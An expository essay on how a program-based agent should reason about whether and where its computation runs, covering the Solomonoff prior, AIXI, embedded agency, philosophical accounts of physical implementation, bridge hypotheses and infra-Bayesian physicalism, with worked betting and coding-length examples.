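# How an Agent Should Reason About Whether Its Own Computation Is Being Run

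## The question and the background it needs

An agent that is a computer program may run on one machine, on many machines at once, inside a simulation, or nowhere. How it should reason about this is a problem in the theory of rational agency. Work on the problem draws on decision theory, algorithmic information theory, and anthropic reasoning. Algorithmic information theory measures simplicity by the length of programs. Anthropic reasoning is the branch of philosophy concerned with what observers can infer from the fact that they exist and from where they find themselves.

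Discussions of the problem often treat three questions as one: whether anything runs the agent's program at all, which of those runs the agent is if several things run it, and how much each run should count when the agent chooses what to do.

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. An agent could know every physical fact about its world, including the address of each computer that runs its program, and still not know which computer it is on. If it learned the address, it would still have to decide whether events on the other computers matter as much as events on its own. Whether anything runs the program at all is harder to settle than it seems. The difference between a program and its instances weakens the argument that an agent must be running if it is in a position to wonder.

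### Programs and instances

A program, or source code, is the abstract rule that determines what an agent does on each input. An instance is one physical run of a program, with a place, a beginning and usually an end. A chess program on a million phones is one program, with one instance for each phone running it. A program is instantiated when at least one physical process runs it. There is dispute over what a process must do to count as running a program.

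A program, like a mathematical function, has definite outputs whether or not anyone computes them. The chess program has a reply to every legal position, including positions that no player will ever reach. Suppose a program outputs "yes" on the input "Does anything run you?" Every instance that gives this answer is right. But the program has the same output in a world where nothing runs it, and there the answer would be wrong. Someone in that world might well work out the output, or at least predict it, by studying the code without executing it, and might then act on the result, so a program can influence events even if it has no instances. Every instance can therefore safely think "I am reasoning, therefore something runs me", but it is unclear whether a program's rule for choosing outputs should rely on this inference.

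If two instances of a deterministic program receive the same inputs, they go through the same steps and return the same outputs. They may run on different hardware or in different places, and their outputs may have different effects, but an instance can't detect any of these differences, or reason differently because of them, unless they change its inputs.

### Credence and the Solomonoff prior

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, an agent responds to a new observation by multiplying its credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. Most credences are about what the world is like, but self-locating credences are about who, where or when one is, given what the world is like. For example, a passenger who has an accurate map of the railway but has slept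 through several stations is uncertain only about where they are on it.

Bayes' rule needs credences to start from, and it does not supply them. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general-purpose starting point, now known as the Solomonoff prior. It presupposes a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program written as a string of bits. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state the prior probability of a string of observations x as

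$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program is minimal if it has no surplus bits at the end. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, interpret M(x) as the probability that the machine's output begins with x when each bit of its input tape is chosen by a coin toss. A given program of length ℓ then appears at the start of the tape with probability 2 to the minus ℓ.

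Suppose that on some toy machine only three minimal programs print a string that begins 0101. One is 3 bits long and continues the alternation forever. Another has 5 bits and prints 0101 followed by nothing but 1s. The last also has 5 bits; it prints 0101 and then falls silent. The prior probability of 0101 is

$$M(0101) = 2^{-3} + 2^{-5} + 2^{-5} = \tfrac{6}{32}$$

Counting tapes gives the same figure. Of the 32 ways to fill the first five cells, four begin with the 3-bit program and one matches each of the other programs.

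An agent that has seen 0101 predicts the next bit by comparing the programs consistent with those bits. It gives probability 4/6 to a 0 and 1/6 to a 1. The remaining 1/6 belongs to the program that prints nothing more, so the predictions for the next bit sum to 5/6. An assignment of probabilities that may sum to less than one in this way is called a semimeasure, and later theories differ over how to interpret the missing probability.

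The prior also covers worlds with chance. Troiani and Murfet explain that some programs in the sum read their instructions from the tape and then use the rest of the tape as random bits, so they can simulate a coin flip or any other computable random process.

Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so ten additional bits divide it by 1,024. The lengths depend on the choice of universal machine U. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, some universal machine prints it from a one-bit program. They propose admitting only "natural" machines, those that can translate one another's programs with a short compiler, but concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". The choice of U hardly matters for long-run prediction, because enough data outweighs a fixed difference in length. It matters more when no further data can arrive to distinguish the hypotheses, and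 an agent unsure which of several identical runs it is may be in that position.

### AIXI

Solomonoff's agent only predicts. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, extended the idea to an agent that acts, which goes by the name AIXI. It exchanges signals with an environment in cycles. In cycle k the agent emits an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a numerical reward r, until the last cycle, m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

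$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum covers every environment program q that would return exactly the listed observations and rewards in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ, and it weights each q by its length, as the Solomonoff prior does. The square bracket adds up the reward from the present cycle to the last. The alternating sums and maxima then go through the future cycles in order, averaging over what the environment might return and picking the best action in each case, until the last cycle. AIXI learns only by dropping from the last sum the programs that conflict with the history so far.

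AIXI defines ideal behaviour, and no physical computer could carry out the calculation exactly. It is relevant here because of how it separates the agent from its environment. The actions are inputs to U, and each q computes the environment's response to them. The formula does not require any q to contain the process that chooses the actions.

### Cartesian and embedded agents

A Cartesian agent is modelled as being outside its world and interacting with it only through inputs and outputs. The name alludes to Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct substances. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule that fixes its action for every possible history. They repeat a common comparison to a person playing a video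 game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is computing the player.

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of such agents, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than the environment, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She is also made of the same kind of parts, and she has no fixed boundary across which all her observations arrive. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, draws the same contrast between "decoupled" agents, which treat their own policies as external to the environment, and embedded ones.

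Emmy is smaller than her environment, so it can contain copies of her, and this bears directly on the three questions. If there are two copies with the same source code and the same experiences, there are two cameras and two pairs of hands, and "Emmy's next observation" could refer to either of two physical events. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one copy should act as though her decision controlled both bodies, and they note that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". Alexei does not face this problem, because his framework assumes one player and one screen from the start. It also assumes that he exists. Kosoy and Appel (2021) write in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that a Cartesian agent perceives its own existence as axiomatic.

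The question took its present form when researchers tried to do for Emmy what Solomonoff and Hutter had done for Alexei. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares (2015) looked for a version of Solomonoff's problem in which the environment computes the agent. An immediate obstacle was that almost no Turing machine contains a given algorithm, and nobody could say precisely what containing one means. Soares expected a good formalisation to clarify how a reasoner's own existence should affect its beliefs. The problem came to be called naturalized induction, meaning induction by an agent that treats itself as a physical part of the world it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant list it among the open problems of "embedded world-models", next to anthropic reasoning, which they describe as reasoning about how many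 copies of oneself exist. GreaterWrong's encyclopedia entry *Naturalized induction* instead treats anthropics as a subproblem of naturalized induction.

An agent that describes the world from no particular standpoint has to find itself in that description before it can compare the description with what it sees. To do this, it needs a bridge hypothesis, a revisable belief about how states of the modelled world correspond to its own observations. The search may turn up no match, one match, or several. Philosophers had already proposed rules for the case of several matches, notably the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), but these were not stated in terms of source code. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) combines this work on self-location with reasoning about source code. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with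 Filan, Kosoy describes an agent that knows its own source code and searches a hypothetical universe for the places where that code is running.

### The ten-run example

A single case shows where the theories disagree. An experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a deterministic program G runs once, in a robot. If it lands tails, G runs in the robot and in nine simulators, which are computers that feed G exactly the inputs the robot's sensors deliver. Every instance receives the same inputs, whichever way the coin lands. These inputs accurately describe the whole setup but don't reveal the result of the toss. The simulators and the robot all run G in the full sense, whatever that turns out to mean.

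G could therefore be in any of eleven positions: the robot after heads, the robot after tails, or one of the nine simulators after tails. Nothing in its inputs favours one position over another. At least one process runs G whichever way the coin lands. The open questions are how much credence G should give to tails, how much it should give to being the robot, and whether ten runs of the same events should count ten times as much as one.

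A bet makes the disagreement measurable. Each instance may buy one ticket, at a price x between 0 and 1, that pays 1 if the coin fell tails and nothing if it fell heads. Each instance bears its own gains and losses. Since all instances share a program and an input, either all of them buy or none does.

| Coin | What runs G | Instances | Result if G's rule is to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | The robot | 1 | −x |
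| Tails | The robot and nine simulators | 10 | 1 − x for each instance, 10(1 − x) altogether |

For example, if G buys at a price of 0.60, the one instance loses 0.60 after heads, and each of the ten instances gains 0.40 after tails, for a total of 4. An agent that cares about the combined winnings of all its instances weighs a loss of 0.60 against a gain of 4, while one that cares only about the robot's money weighs the same loss against a gain of 0.40. The set-up does not specify which of these G should care about or what credence in tails it should use. A theory that answers both questions also determines the highest price at which G should buy.

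## When a physical process counts as running a program

G cannot count the machines that run it without a standard for what counts as running, and computer science does not supply one. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, compares the theory of computation to number theory, which can't be used to count the clouds in the sky until somebody has decided what counts as one cloud. Likewise, the theory of computation explains a lot about a chip once an engineer has specified which voltages stand for 0 and which for 1, but it provides no way to tell chips from rocks in the first place.

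Philosophers call this the problem of implementation. Most of them came to it by asking whether running the right program is enough to have a mind, but their answers apply equally to an agent that wants to count its own instances.

### The simple mapping account and Putnam's argument

The most permissive answer is the simple mapping account, which goes back to papers Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. It is easiest to state for a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a table that fixes which state follows which. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* defines the account, an object runs an automaton if someone can pair the object's physical states with the automaton's states so that the two change in step.

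The encyclopedia's example is a rock in the morning sun. Over four time steps, its temperature climbs from T to T+3. An automaton alternates between two states, 0 and 1. If we pair T and T+2 with 0, and T+1 and T+3 with 1, the rock goes through 0101, so it runs the automaton. Under a different pairing, it runs a different automaton, such as one that moves from 0 to 1 and stays there.

| Time step | Rock's temperature | State of the alternating automaton | State of the automaton that stays at 1 |
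|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | T+1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | T+2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | T+3 | 1 | 1 |

Nothing about the rock favours one pairing over the other. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary object can be paired in this way with every inputless automaton, meaning one that nothing outside affects. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the steps. Putnam assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. He divides the period into as many intervals as the automaton has steps, and groups together all the exact states that the object passes through in each interval. Since no exact state recurs, the groups do not overlap. He then pairs each group with the state the automaton should be in during that interval, so the object goes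 through the right sequence.

Putnam conceded that inputs and outputs restrict the pairing, since a rock has no keyboard or screen. For automata with inputs and outputs, he concluded only that any system with the right input-output behavior runs every automaton with that behavior. Chalmers gives the example of two automata that output 0 whatever number they receive. One does so immediately, while the other first tests exhaustively whether the number is prime. On Putnam's argument, a device that runs the first also runs the second.

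G has inputs, but they do little to rule out rocks as implementations. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, considers a single run of a program instead of the whole automaton. Once the inputs of a run are fixed, the program goes through one unbranching sequence of states, and Putnam's method can map that sequence onto any open physical system. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) starts from this argument and describes Putnam's premise as widely accepted among researchers in "natural computation".

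### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam's pairing covers only what happened, while a program also fixes what would have happened in other circumstances. He therefore requires that if the object were in a state paired with 0, however it got there, it would go on to a state paired with 1. The rock fails this test because at the same temperature T it warms up in the morning and cools in the evening. It also fails if the automaton has states that never came up during the run, since nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam found only a trace in the rock, which is the list of states from one run. Chalmers remarks that a videotape of someone's life also goes through the right sequence of states but isn't a cognitive system.

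He then shows that this requirement is easier to meet than it looks. He adds a clock and a dial to the rock. The clock steps reliably through a series of readings, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. He pairs the clock readings at dial setting 1 with the states from the actual run, then pairs any leftover states with the readings at setting 2, and so on. Every required claim about what the system would have done is now true, so anything with a clock and a dial runs every inputless automaton.

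This is harder when the automaton takes inputs, because its next state then depends on them. A device that keeps a log of its inputs solves the problem. Each possible log corresponds to one history, so it can stand for the state the automaton would have reached after that history. Even the device that just outputs 0 counts as running the prime test if it has a dial and a log.

Chalmers concluded that the problem was treating a state as a single undivided thing. He proposed the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of components, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the right transitions must follow from every combination of component values. This rules out the log in practice, because when the components can vary independently, each would have to record the earlier values of all the others. With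 three components, the record triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Chalmers admitted that such a system would still satisfy his definition if it could exist. He also worried that requiring separate regions was too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves its data from place to place.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop Chalmers's idea for neural networks. On their account, a network runs an algorithm if changing part of its activity has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. Trained networks spread each piece of information over many neurons, so the account lets the researcher redescribe the activity in new variables before looking for a match. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation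 Dilemma*, proved that if any redescription is allowed, then under mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm, even under interventions. They also obtained a perfect match between an algorithm for a grammatical task and language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

This is Putnam's problem again, in a setting where the counterfactuals hold. Requiring the counterfactuals to hold is not enough without some limit on which physical states can be paired with which program states. Sutter et al.'s result does not apply if researchers allow only linear redescriptions, but an agent trying to determine whether its computation is being run needs a better reason for that limit than convenience.

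Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini offer such a reason in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). They require each physical state to reveal exactly as much about the rest of the computation as the automaton's own state does. The rock violates this requirement because its temperature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, shows whether it is at the first 1 or the second, while the automaton's state shows only that it is at a 1. According to Kersten's review of the book, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation* (2026), they use the same requirement to reject a construction modelled on Chalmers's.

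### Maudlin's idle machinery

Relying on counterfactuals also creates a problem, which Maudlin (1989) had described some years earlier in *Computation and Consciousness*. He imagines a clockwork computer, Klara, whose memory is a row of water troughs, each representing a bit by being full or empty. Maudlin then designs a simpler machine, Olympia, to repeat Klara's run of a program from one particular starting pattern of troughs. He lines up the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them and sends a mechanical arm along the row, filling or emptying each one exactly as Klara did. The arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs held, so by itself it runs nothing of interest.

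Maudlin next gives every trough a float and chains each float to a stopped copy of Klara. If a trough held something unexpected, its float would move and release the copy, which would finish the run correctly. Olympia now behaves correctly on every starting pattern, so she satisfies the counterfactuals and runs the program. Yet on the expected pattern, no float moves and every copy of Klara stands still throughout. If a strip of metal were hung between the gears of each copy, touching nothing, any released copy would jam. Olympia would then no longer run the program, although every event in the run would be the same as before. Rust that weakened the chains would have the same effect.

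Maudlin argues against the view that running a suitable program is sufficient for consciousness. He assumes that what someone experiences at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time, which the strips don't change. He does not deny that Olympia runs the program when the strips are absent. A defender of Chalmers can therefore keep the counterfactual standard as a definition of running a program, but has to explain why this property matters if a strip of metal can remove it without touching anything.

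The same difficulty arises with ordinary machinery in the ten-run example. Suppose one simulator has a dead circuit that would matter only for inputs it never receives. On a strict reading of the counterfactual standard, that simulator does not run G, although it goes through every step the others do. Chalmers allows a looser reading, since he asks for the right transition in "all (or perhaps most)" situations. If "most" is enough, one dead circuit no longer disqualifies the simulator, but the standard then depends on a threshold that nobody has specified.

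Some replies to Maudlin focus on how Olympia is built. Colin Klein's *Olympia and Other O-Machines* accepts that Olympia computes, but classes it with Turing's O-machines, which consult an "oracle" for answers they do not work out themselves. If so, the example would not count against claims about ordinary Turing machines. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that the parts responsible for the counterfactuals must also be active in the actual run. This condition excludes Olympia, whose spare Klaras do nothing, but admits a machine that reads and rewrites the relevant memory at every step. Its implications are less clear for an ordinary program, which usually contains instructions that a given run never reaches.

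### The mechanistic account

Another approach starts from what a device is for. Piccinini, in *Computing Mechanisms*, defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce output strings from input strings, and possibly internal states, by a general rule that applies to all the relevant strings. "Function" is meant here as it is when we say that a heart's function is to pump blood. A rock's parts have no such function, so a rock doesn't run a program, no matter how someone pairs its states with the program's.

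If a computer programmed to calculate one function malfunctions and gives a wrong answer, the mechanistic account implies that it has miscalculated that function, whereas a purely causal account implies that it has correctly calculated some other one. On the mechanistic account, the dead circuit is therefore a fault in a machine for running G. A fault that plays no part in the run gives little reason to stop counting the machine as running G.

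Maley criticizes the requirement that computation be medium-independent, meaning that the same computation could take place in voltages, gears or water. He considers a lawn sprinkler, which has a purpose and turns water pressure and nozzle position into a jet according to a rule. If medium independence means only that the rule ignores the water's other properties, the sprinkler computes. If it means that the rule must concern abstract values such as "high" and "low", somebody has to say which physical quantities those are. Engineers do this for their chips, but nobody has done it for neurons, so the account would have to presuppose that brains compute. The objection doesn't apply to the simulators in the ten-run example, because they are engineered, but it does apply when an agent looks for itself throughout a universe, including in places that no engineer designed.

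The account still has defenders. Anderson and Piccinini consider it compatible with their limits on mapping, and Kersten, who has defended a version of it, asks whether their new theory makes it obsolete. But the account poses a difficulty for an agent that wants to count its instances. If functions come only from design or evolution, a perfect duplicate of a simulator would not run G if the duplicate formed by accident, and nothing in G's inputs would reveal the difference.

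### Recordings and the count of runs

In the original ten-run example, all nine simulators run G in the full sense. Suppose instead that one of them merely replays a recording of another simulator. It steps through the same internal states and emits the same outputs, but would do so whatever inputs arrived. An Olympia-like variant adds an idle backup computer that would take over if the inputs ever departed from the recording. The standards give different totals after tails:

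| Standard for running G | Total if one simulator is a plain recording | Total if that recording has an idle backup |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping, for the run's sequence of states alone | No useful total: rocks count too | No useful total: rocks count too |
| Simple mapping, with matching inputs and outputs | 10 | 10 |
| Counterfactual | 9 | 10 |
| Counterfactual, with the relevant parts active | 9 | 9 |
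| Mechanistic | 9 | 10, if the function of the whole device decides |

On the most permissive standard, the rocks run G after heads as well, so the toss makes no clear difference to the number of instances. The counterfactual and mechanistic standards both exclude the plain recording, because it is a trace and applies no general rule to its inputs. Both count the version with a backup, although Chalmers suggested also requiring that one uniform mechanism underlie each transition, which might exclude it.

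These totals affect the price at which G breaks even on the bet. If G starts from the coin's even odds and cares about the combined winnings of its instances, that price is n/(n + 1), where n is the number of instances that exist after tails. If recordings do not count as instances, one recording among the nine simulators lowers the price from 10/11, about 0.91, to 0.90, and nine recordings lower it to 0.50.

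Even without recordings, the number of runs need not equal the number of machines. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to run several complex automata at once. Partial or redundant runs also raise the question of how much each should count. Infra-Bayesian physicalism uses its own standard, the bridge transform, which starts from what the physical world determines about programs' outputs.

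A recording can matter to G's choice even if it is not an instance of G. If G's rule is to buy a ticket, the recorded simulator bought one, so the replay produces the same order, which leads to a real payment if the experimenter honours it. The replay also passes through the same states G went through when it concluded that it was not a recording. If the replay counts as a run, one of the ten instances has reasoned exactly like the others and is wrong; otherwise, no instance has made a mistake.

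## How an agent links its model of the world to its own observations

If G had a settled standard for what counts as running a program, it could count its instances on a complete map of the universe, but it still could not tell whether the map was right. To check the map, G has to compare it with inputs such as the pixel values from a camera. Because the map describes the states of particles, G needs a bridge rule that specifies which particles make up the camera and how their states become pixel values.

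### Cai and the tiles

Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary agent called Cai, whose only data are sequences of cyan (C), magenta (M) and yellow (Y). So far Cai has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and it has to predict the next group. It supposes that it is the black tile in the middle of a closed grid of nine tiles, each white, black or gray, which change according to fixed local laws. In this model, tiles don't affect each other diagonally, so Cai can sense only its four direct neighbours. It guesses that the colours in each group correspond to the south, west, north and east tiles, in that order.

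Bensinger gives two hypotheses that account for the data:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| How tiles appear to Cai | Black as cyan, white as yellow, gray as magenta | The same, except that a gray tile to the north appears cyan |
| How tiles change | Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white and a gray one turns black, and a black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third | Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades |
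| North tile in the third group | Black | Gray |

The hypotheses explain the cyan in the third position of CYCM differently. On Hypothesis A, the north tile really turned black, so the laws need extra clauses to explain how a white tile can turn black and then white again. On Hypothesis B, the tile was gray and Cai's senses misreported it. A has a simpler bridge than B but more complex physics. The two hypotheses also imply different current grids and different future colours.

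The first row of the table contains the bridge hypotheses, which are bridge rules that Cai can revise as data come in. Without that row, Cai still has a full description of the grid but can't use it to predict what it will see. Bayes' rule requires the probability of seeing cyan given the hypothesis, and a hypothesis that mentions only black, white and gray tiles doesn't give one. Painting the imagined tiles cyan, magenta and yellow would not help, because the cyan of a tile Cai has never seen and the cyan in its data would still be different things, and Cai would need a rule to match them.

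In a sequel, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger says that without a bridge hypothesis, Cai collects visual data and then throws them away. The only framework he thought might work without bridge hypotheses was updateless decision theory, which chooses a policy in advance and has no hypotheses to update.

A bridge can also link an agent's data to its own hardware. Bensinger's example is an internal reading of memory use, which is evidence that the universe contains a copy of the agent with at least that much memory. In the ten-run example, this reading would be the same in the robot and in every simulator, so after tails, G could attach its bridge in any of ten places.

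Designers could avoid bridge hypotheses by building in one fixed rule. Bensinger objects that designers don't know for certain how perception arises from physics, and that the rule may become false when the agent's hardware changes. But an agent that is free to choose any bridge can justify any world. It could decide that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate, complicated bridge from each atom to some part of its experience. This is the same problem as Putnam's rock, and here the agent can guard against it by penalizing hypotheses for the length of their bridges. It can't demand the shortest possible bridge, though, because under that bridge whatever the agent experiences exists, and the physical world is made of objects shaped like the agent's own mental states.

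### Learning the world and the bridge together

Naturalized induction requires an agent to learn the world and the bridge together, since its data only ever test the two in combination. A simple way to extend the Solomonoff prior is to give each pair of a physical theory P and a bridge B the weight

$$2^{-(\ell(P)+\ell(B))}$$

Suppose Hypothesis A needs 40 bits for its laws and 10 for its bridge, while Hypothesis B needs 25 and 20. The totals are 50 and 45 bits, so B gets 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of A. If each bit of bridge counted double, the totals would be 60 and 65, and A would get 32 times the weight of B. Bensinger worries that a designer who treats bridges as a separate category may penalize them too much or too little, and Cai can't learn the right penalty from its data.

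Solomonoff's problem has a class of possible environments, a score for the agent's predictions in each, and a weighting that favours simple environments. Soares asked what would have to replace each part for an embedded agent. The class must include the real world, whatever that turns out to be. Soares argues that an agent meant to be a better scientist than its programmers shouldn't have to assume that they got physics right. Present-day physics seems computable to any finite precision, but reality once looked Newtonian.

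Scoring an embedded agent is also harder. In Solomonoff's problem, the agent receives observations through one fixed channel, and its score measures how well it predicts them. An embedded agent can build new sensors or make its surroundings more predictable, and its surroundings can alter its internal workings. Soares asks whether the agent should get credit for building new sensors, and leaves the question open.

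He also gives an example, the Heating Up game, in which the agent's input and output channels leave out an important effect of its computation. A box holds ten prizes and is meant to release one to each agent. The agent can take its one prize, or it can do a very large calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer in the box detects heat from the agent's hardware and destroys the prizes if there is too much. The agent can therefore destroy the prizes by computing too much, whatever signal it finally sends. A bridge from camera to inputs and from outputs to motors cannot represent this effect, so the agent also needs a bridge from its computations to the hardware that performs them.

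### The bridge inside the shortest program

One reply is that Solomonoff induction already finds the bridge. A commenter on Bensinger's essay explains how this would work for AIXI. Some program computes the state of the universe at each moment, then applies a function that locates the machine running the agent and reads off its input bits. If this is the shortest program that reproduces the agent's data, it gets the most weight, and its second step is a bridge that nobody had to build in.

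The cost of finding it is also limited. If a program made of physics and a bridge prints the observations x₁, x₂ and so on, that program alone contributes enough to the Solomonoff prior to guarantee, for every n,

$$-\log_2 M(x_1 \ldots x_n) \;\le\; \ell(P) + \ell(B)$$

The left side is the agent's total surprise over the first n observations. An observation to which the agent gave probability 1/2 adds one bit, and one it was nearly certain of adds very little. If describing the physics, including its starting conditions, takes 1,000 bits and describing the bridge takes 2,000, the agent's total surprise never exceeds 3,000 bits, however long it runs.

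Kosoy and Appel anticipate this reply in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* and answer that learning time can grow much faster than description length. In their example game, the agent must enter the right n-digit password to earn a reward, and may try again after each wrong guess. If the digits are binary, each additional digit adds one bit to the description of the game and doubles the number of possible passwords. A 20-digit password takes about 524,000 attempts on average, and a 40-digit one takes about 550 billion.

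The example is consistent with the limit on surprise. The agent expects each attempt to fail, so the failures hardly surprise it, and its total surprise up to and including the successful attempt is only n bits. It does lose time, but an ideal agent loses as much as a bounded one, since no amount of calculation reveals a password that the environment hasn't leaked.

That shows that some bits are very hard to learn, but not that the bits of a bridge are among them. The agent can test its beliefs about how the camera works against every frame, without first guessing the whole bridge. The part of the bridge that runs from outputs to motors is more like a password, because the agent has to send signals to find out what they do. But a robot that sends the wrong signal will usually see some part of itself move, which tells it more than a wrong guess in the password game would.

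The search for a bridge is a more serious obstacle, though only for bounded agents. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible bridges of 100 bits. Solomonoff's ideal inductor considers all of them at once, which no physical computer could do. Kosoy and Appel note that the computation required can rise steeply as hypotheses get longer, because the agent has more of them to evaluate.

Kosoy and Appel also think the bridge probably needs more bits than the laws of physics. Kosoy told Filan that physicists have simple and elegant equations for quantum fields, but that translating them into what a camera sees is "something monstrous". The agent was meant to favour short programs because the world seems to follow simple laws. If the bridge makes up most of a correct hypothesis, the agent is mainly measuring the simplicity of the bridge rather than of those laws. Kosoy and Appel add that such an agent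 initially finds it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot, since the bridges to each are about equally long. They concede that the bridge is short compared with a full description of the state of the universe.

How much harm a long bridge does depends on the competing hypotheses. When two theories of physics use the same bridge, its length cancels out. A theory of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰ times the weight of one with 1,010 bits, whether the bridge adds 20 bits to both or 2,000. The dust hypothesis loses almost all its weight as soon as the camera shows a room instead of noise. A long bridge does more harm when a rival fits the data equally well with a much shorter one, such as a hypothesis on which simulators write the agent's inputs somewhere that is easy to describe. Even an agent with unlimited computing power is vulnerable to such a rival.

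### The problem of privilege

Kosoy and Appel have a further objection, which Ogren (*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, 2025) calls the problem of privilege and describes as the main motivation for their theory. If someone throws a towel over an agent's camera and every pixel goes black for the first time, the agent might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, then doubles. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis at once because no law of nature refers to that camera, but for a Cartesian agent it is a small change to its best theory.

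To see why, suppose again that physics takes 1,000 bits and the bridge takes 2,000. The program that predicts the agent's inputs already computes the pixels, because they are its output. A clause that begins "if every pixel is black" can reuse them, so it might need only 10 bits for the condition and 10 for the change in physics. A law stated purely in terms of particles has to specify from scratch which particles make up the camera and which of their states count as black. Just picking out a region one centimetre across in the observable universe takes roughly 290 bits, and the full specification would be about as long as the bridge.

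| | The law can refer to pixels | The law can refer only to particles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary physics | 3,000 bits | 3,000 bits |
| Physics changes when every pixel is black | 3,020 bits | 5,020 bits |
| Weight of the change relative to ordinary physics | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 10⁶⁰⁸ |

The agent can't reduce the figure of one in a million by gathering more data, because both hypotheses make the same predictions until the first black frame. The figure also covers only one change. The combined weight of every change that might follow a black frame could approach 2⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 1,000, which is the weight of the condition alone. Many other simple pixel patterns that the agent has never seen raise the same doubts.

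This objection applies to ideal agents. The limit on total surprise still holds, and one harmless black frame refutes the hypothesis, so an agent that only makes predictions loses little. But an agent that acts has to decide whether to let the towel cover its camera before it sees what happens. If the stakes are high, a 1 in 1,000 chance that physics will change could lead it to devote much of its resources to guarding the camera.

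Keeping the physics and the bridge in separate programs, as in the formula for pairs, solves only half of the problem, because the bridge can still refer to pixels even though the laws no longer can. For example, a bridge could invert the colours of every frame after the first all-black one. That exception would also take about 20 bits to specify, and it is the same kind as the exception for northern grays in Cai's Hypothesis B. The agent would expect physics to carry on as usual but would doubt, for no good reason, what its own camera would show next. Kosoy and Appel's theory instead uses no bridge rules.

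### Theories of origin

People often find a theory more credible if it explains how they came to exist. Kosoy and Appel give evolution as an example, and point out that the theory then helps people make practical predictions, such as that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. They argue that a Cartesian agent can't reason this way, because it has nothing about its own existence to explain.

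Suppose that an agent like this one exists with probability 0.9 on theory S and 0.001 on theory T. If the agent starts with equal credence in both theories and counts its existence as evidence, then by Bayes' rule its credence in S rises to 0.9/0.901, or about 0.999. If instead every hypothesis it considers already includes an agent receiving observations, its existence has probability 1 on both theories, and its credence in S stays at 0.5.

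Suppose we change the ten-run example so that nothing runs G after heads, while the ten machines still run it after tails. Any instance of G could then work out that the coin fell tails. An agent that takes its existence for granted would keep its credence at 0.5 and refuse a ticket priced at 0.60, although no instance could lose money by buying one. Ogren describes how an agent of Kosoy and Appel's kind would avoid this mistake. When making decisions, it gives most weight to hypotheses on which something is likely to run its code, because those are the ones where its choices have an effect. In the original example, something runs G whichever way the coin lands, so the fact that G is running doesn't favour tails.

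In her interview with Filan, Kosoy makes the stronger claim that events before the agent existed are "just not defined" for a Cartesian agent. This goes too far if the reply about shortest programs is right, because the shortest program that predicts the agent's inputs may well simulate the universe from its beginning, including the evolution of whoever built the agent. The agent could also learn about resistant bacteria by watching bacteria.

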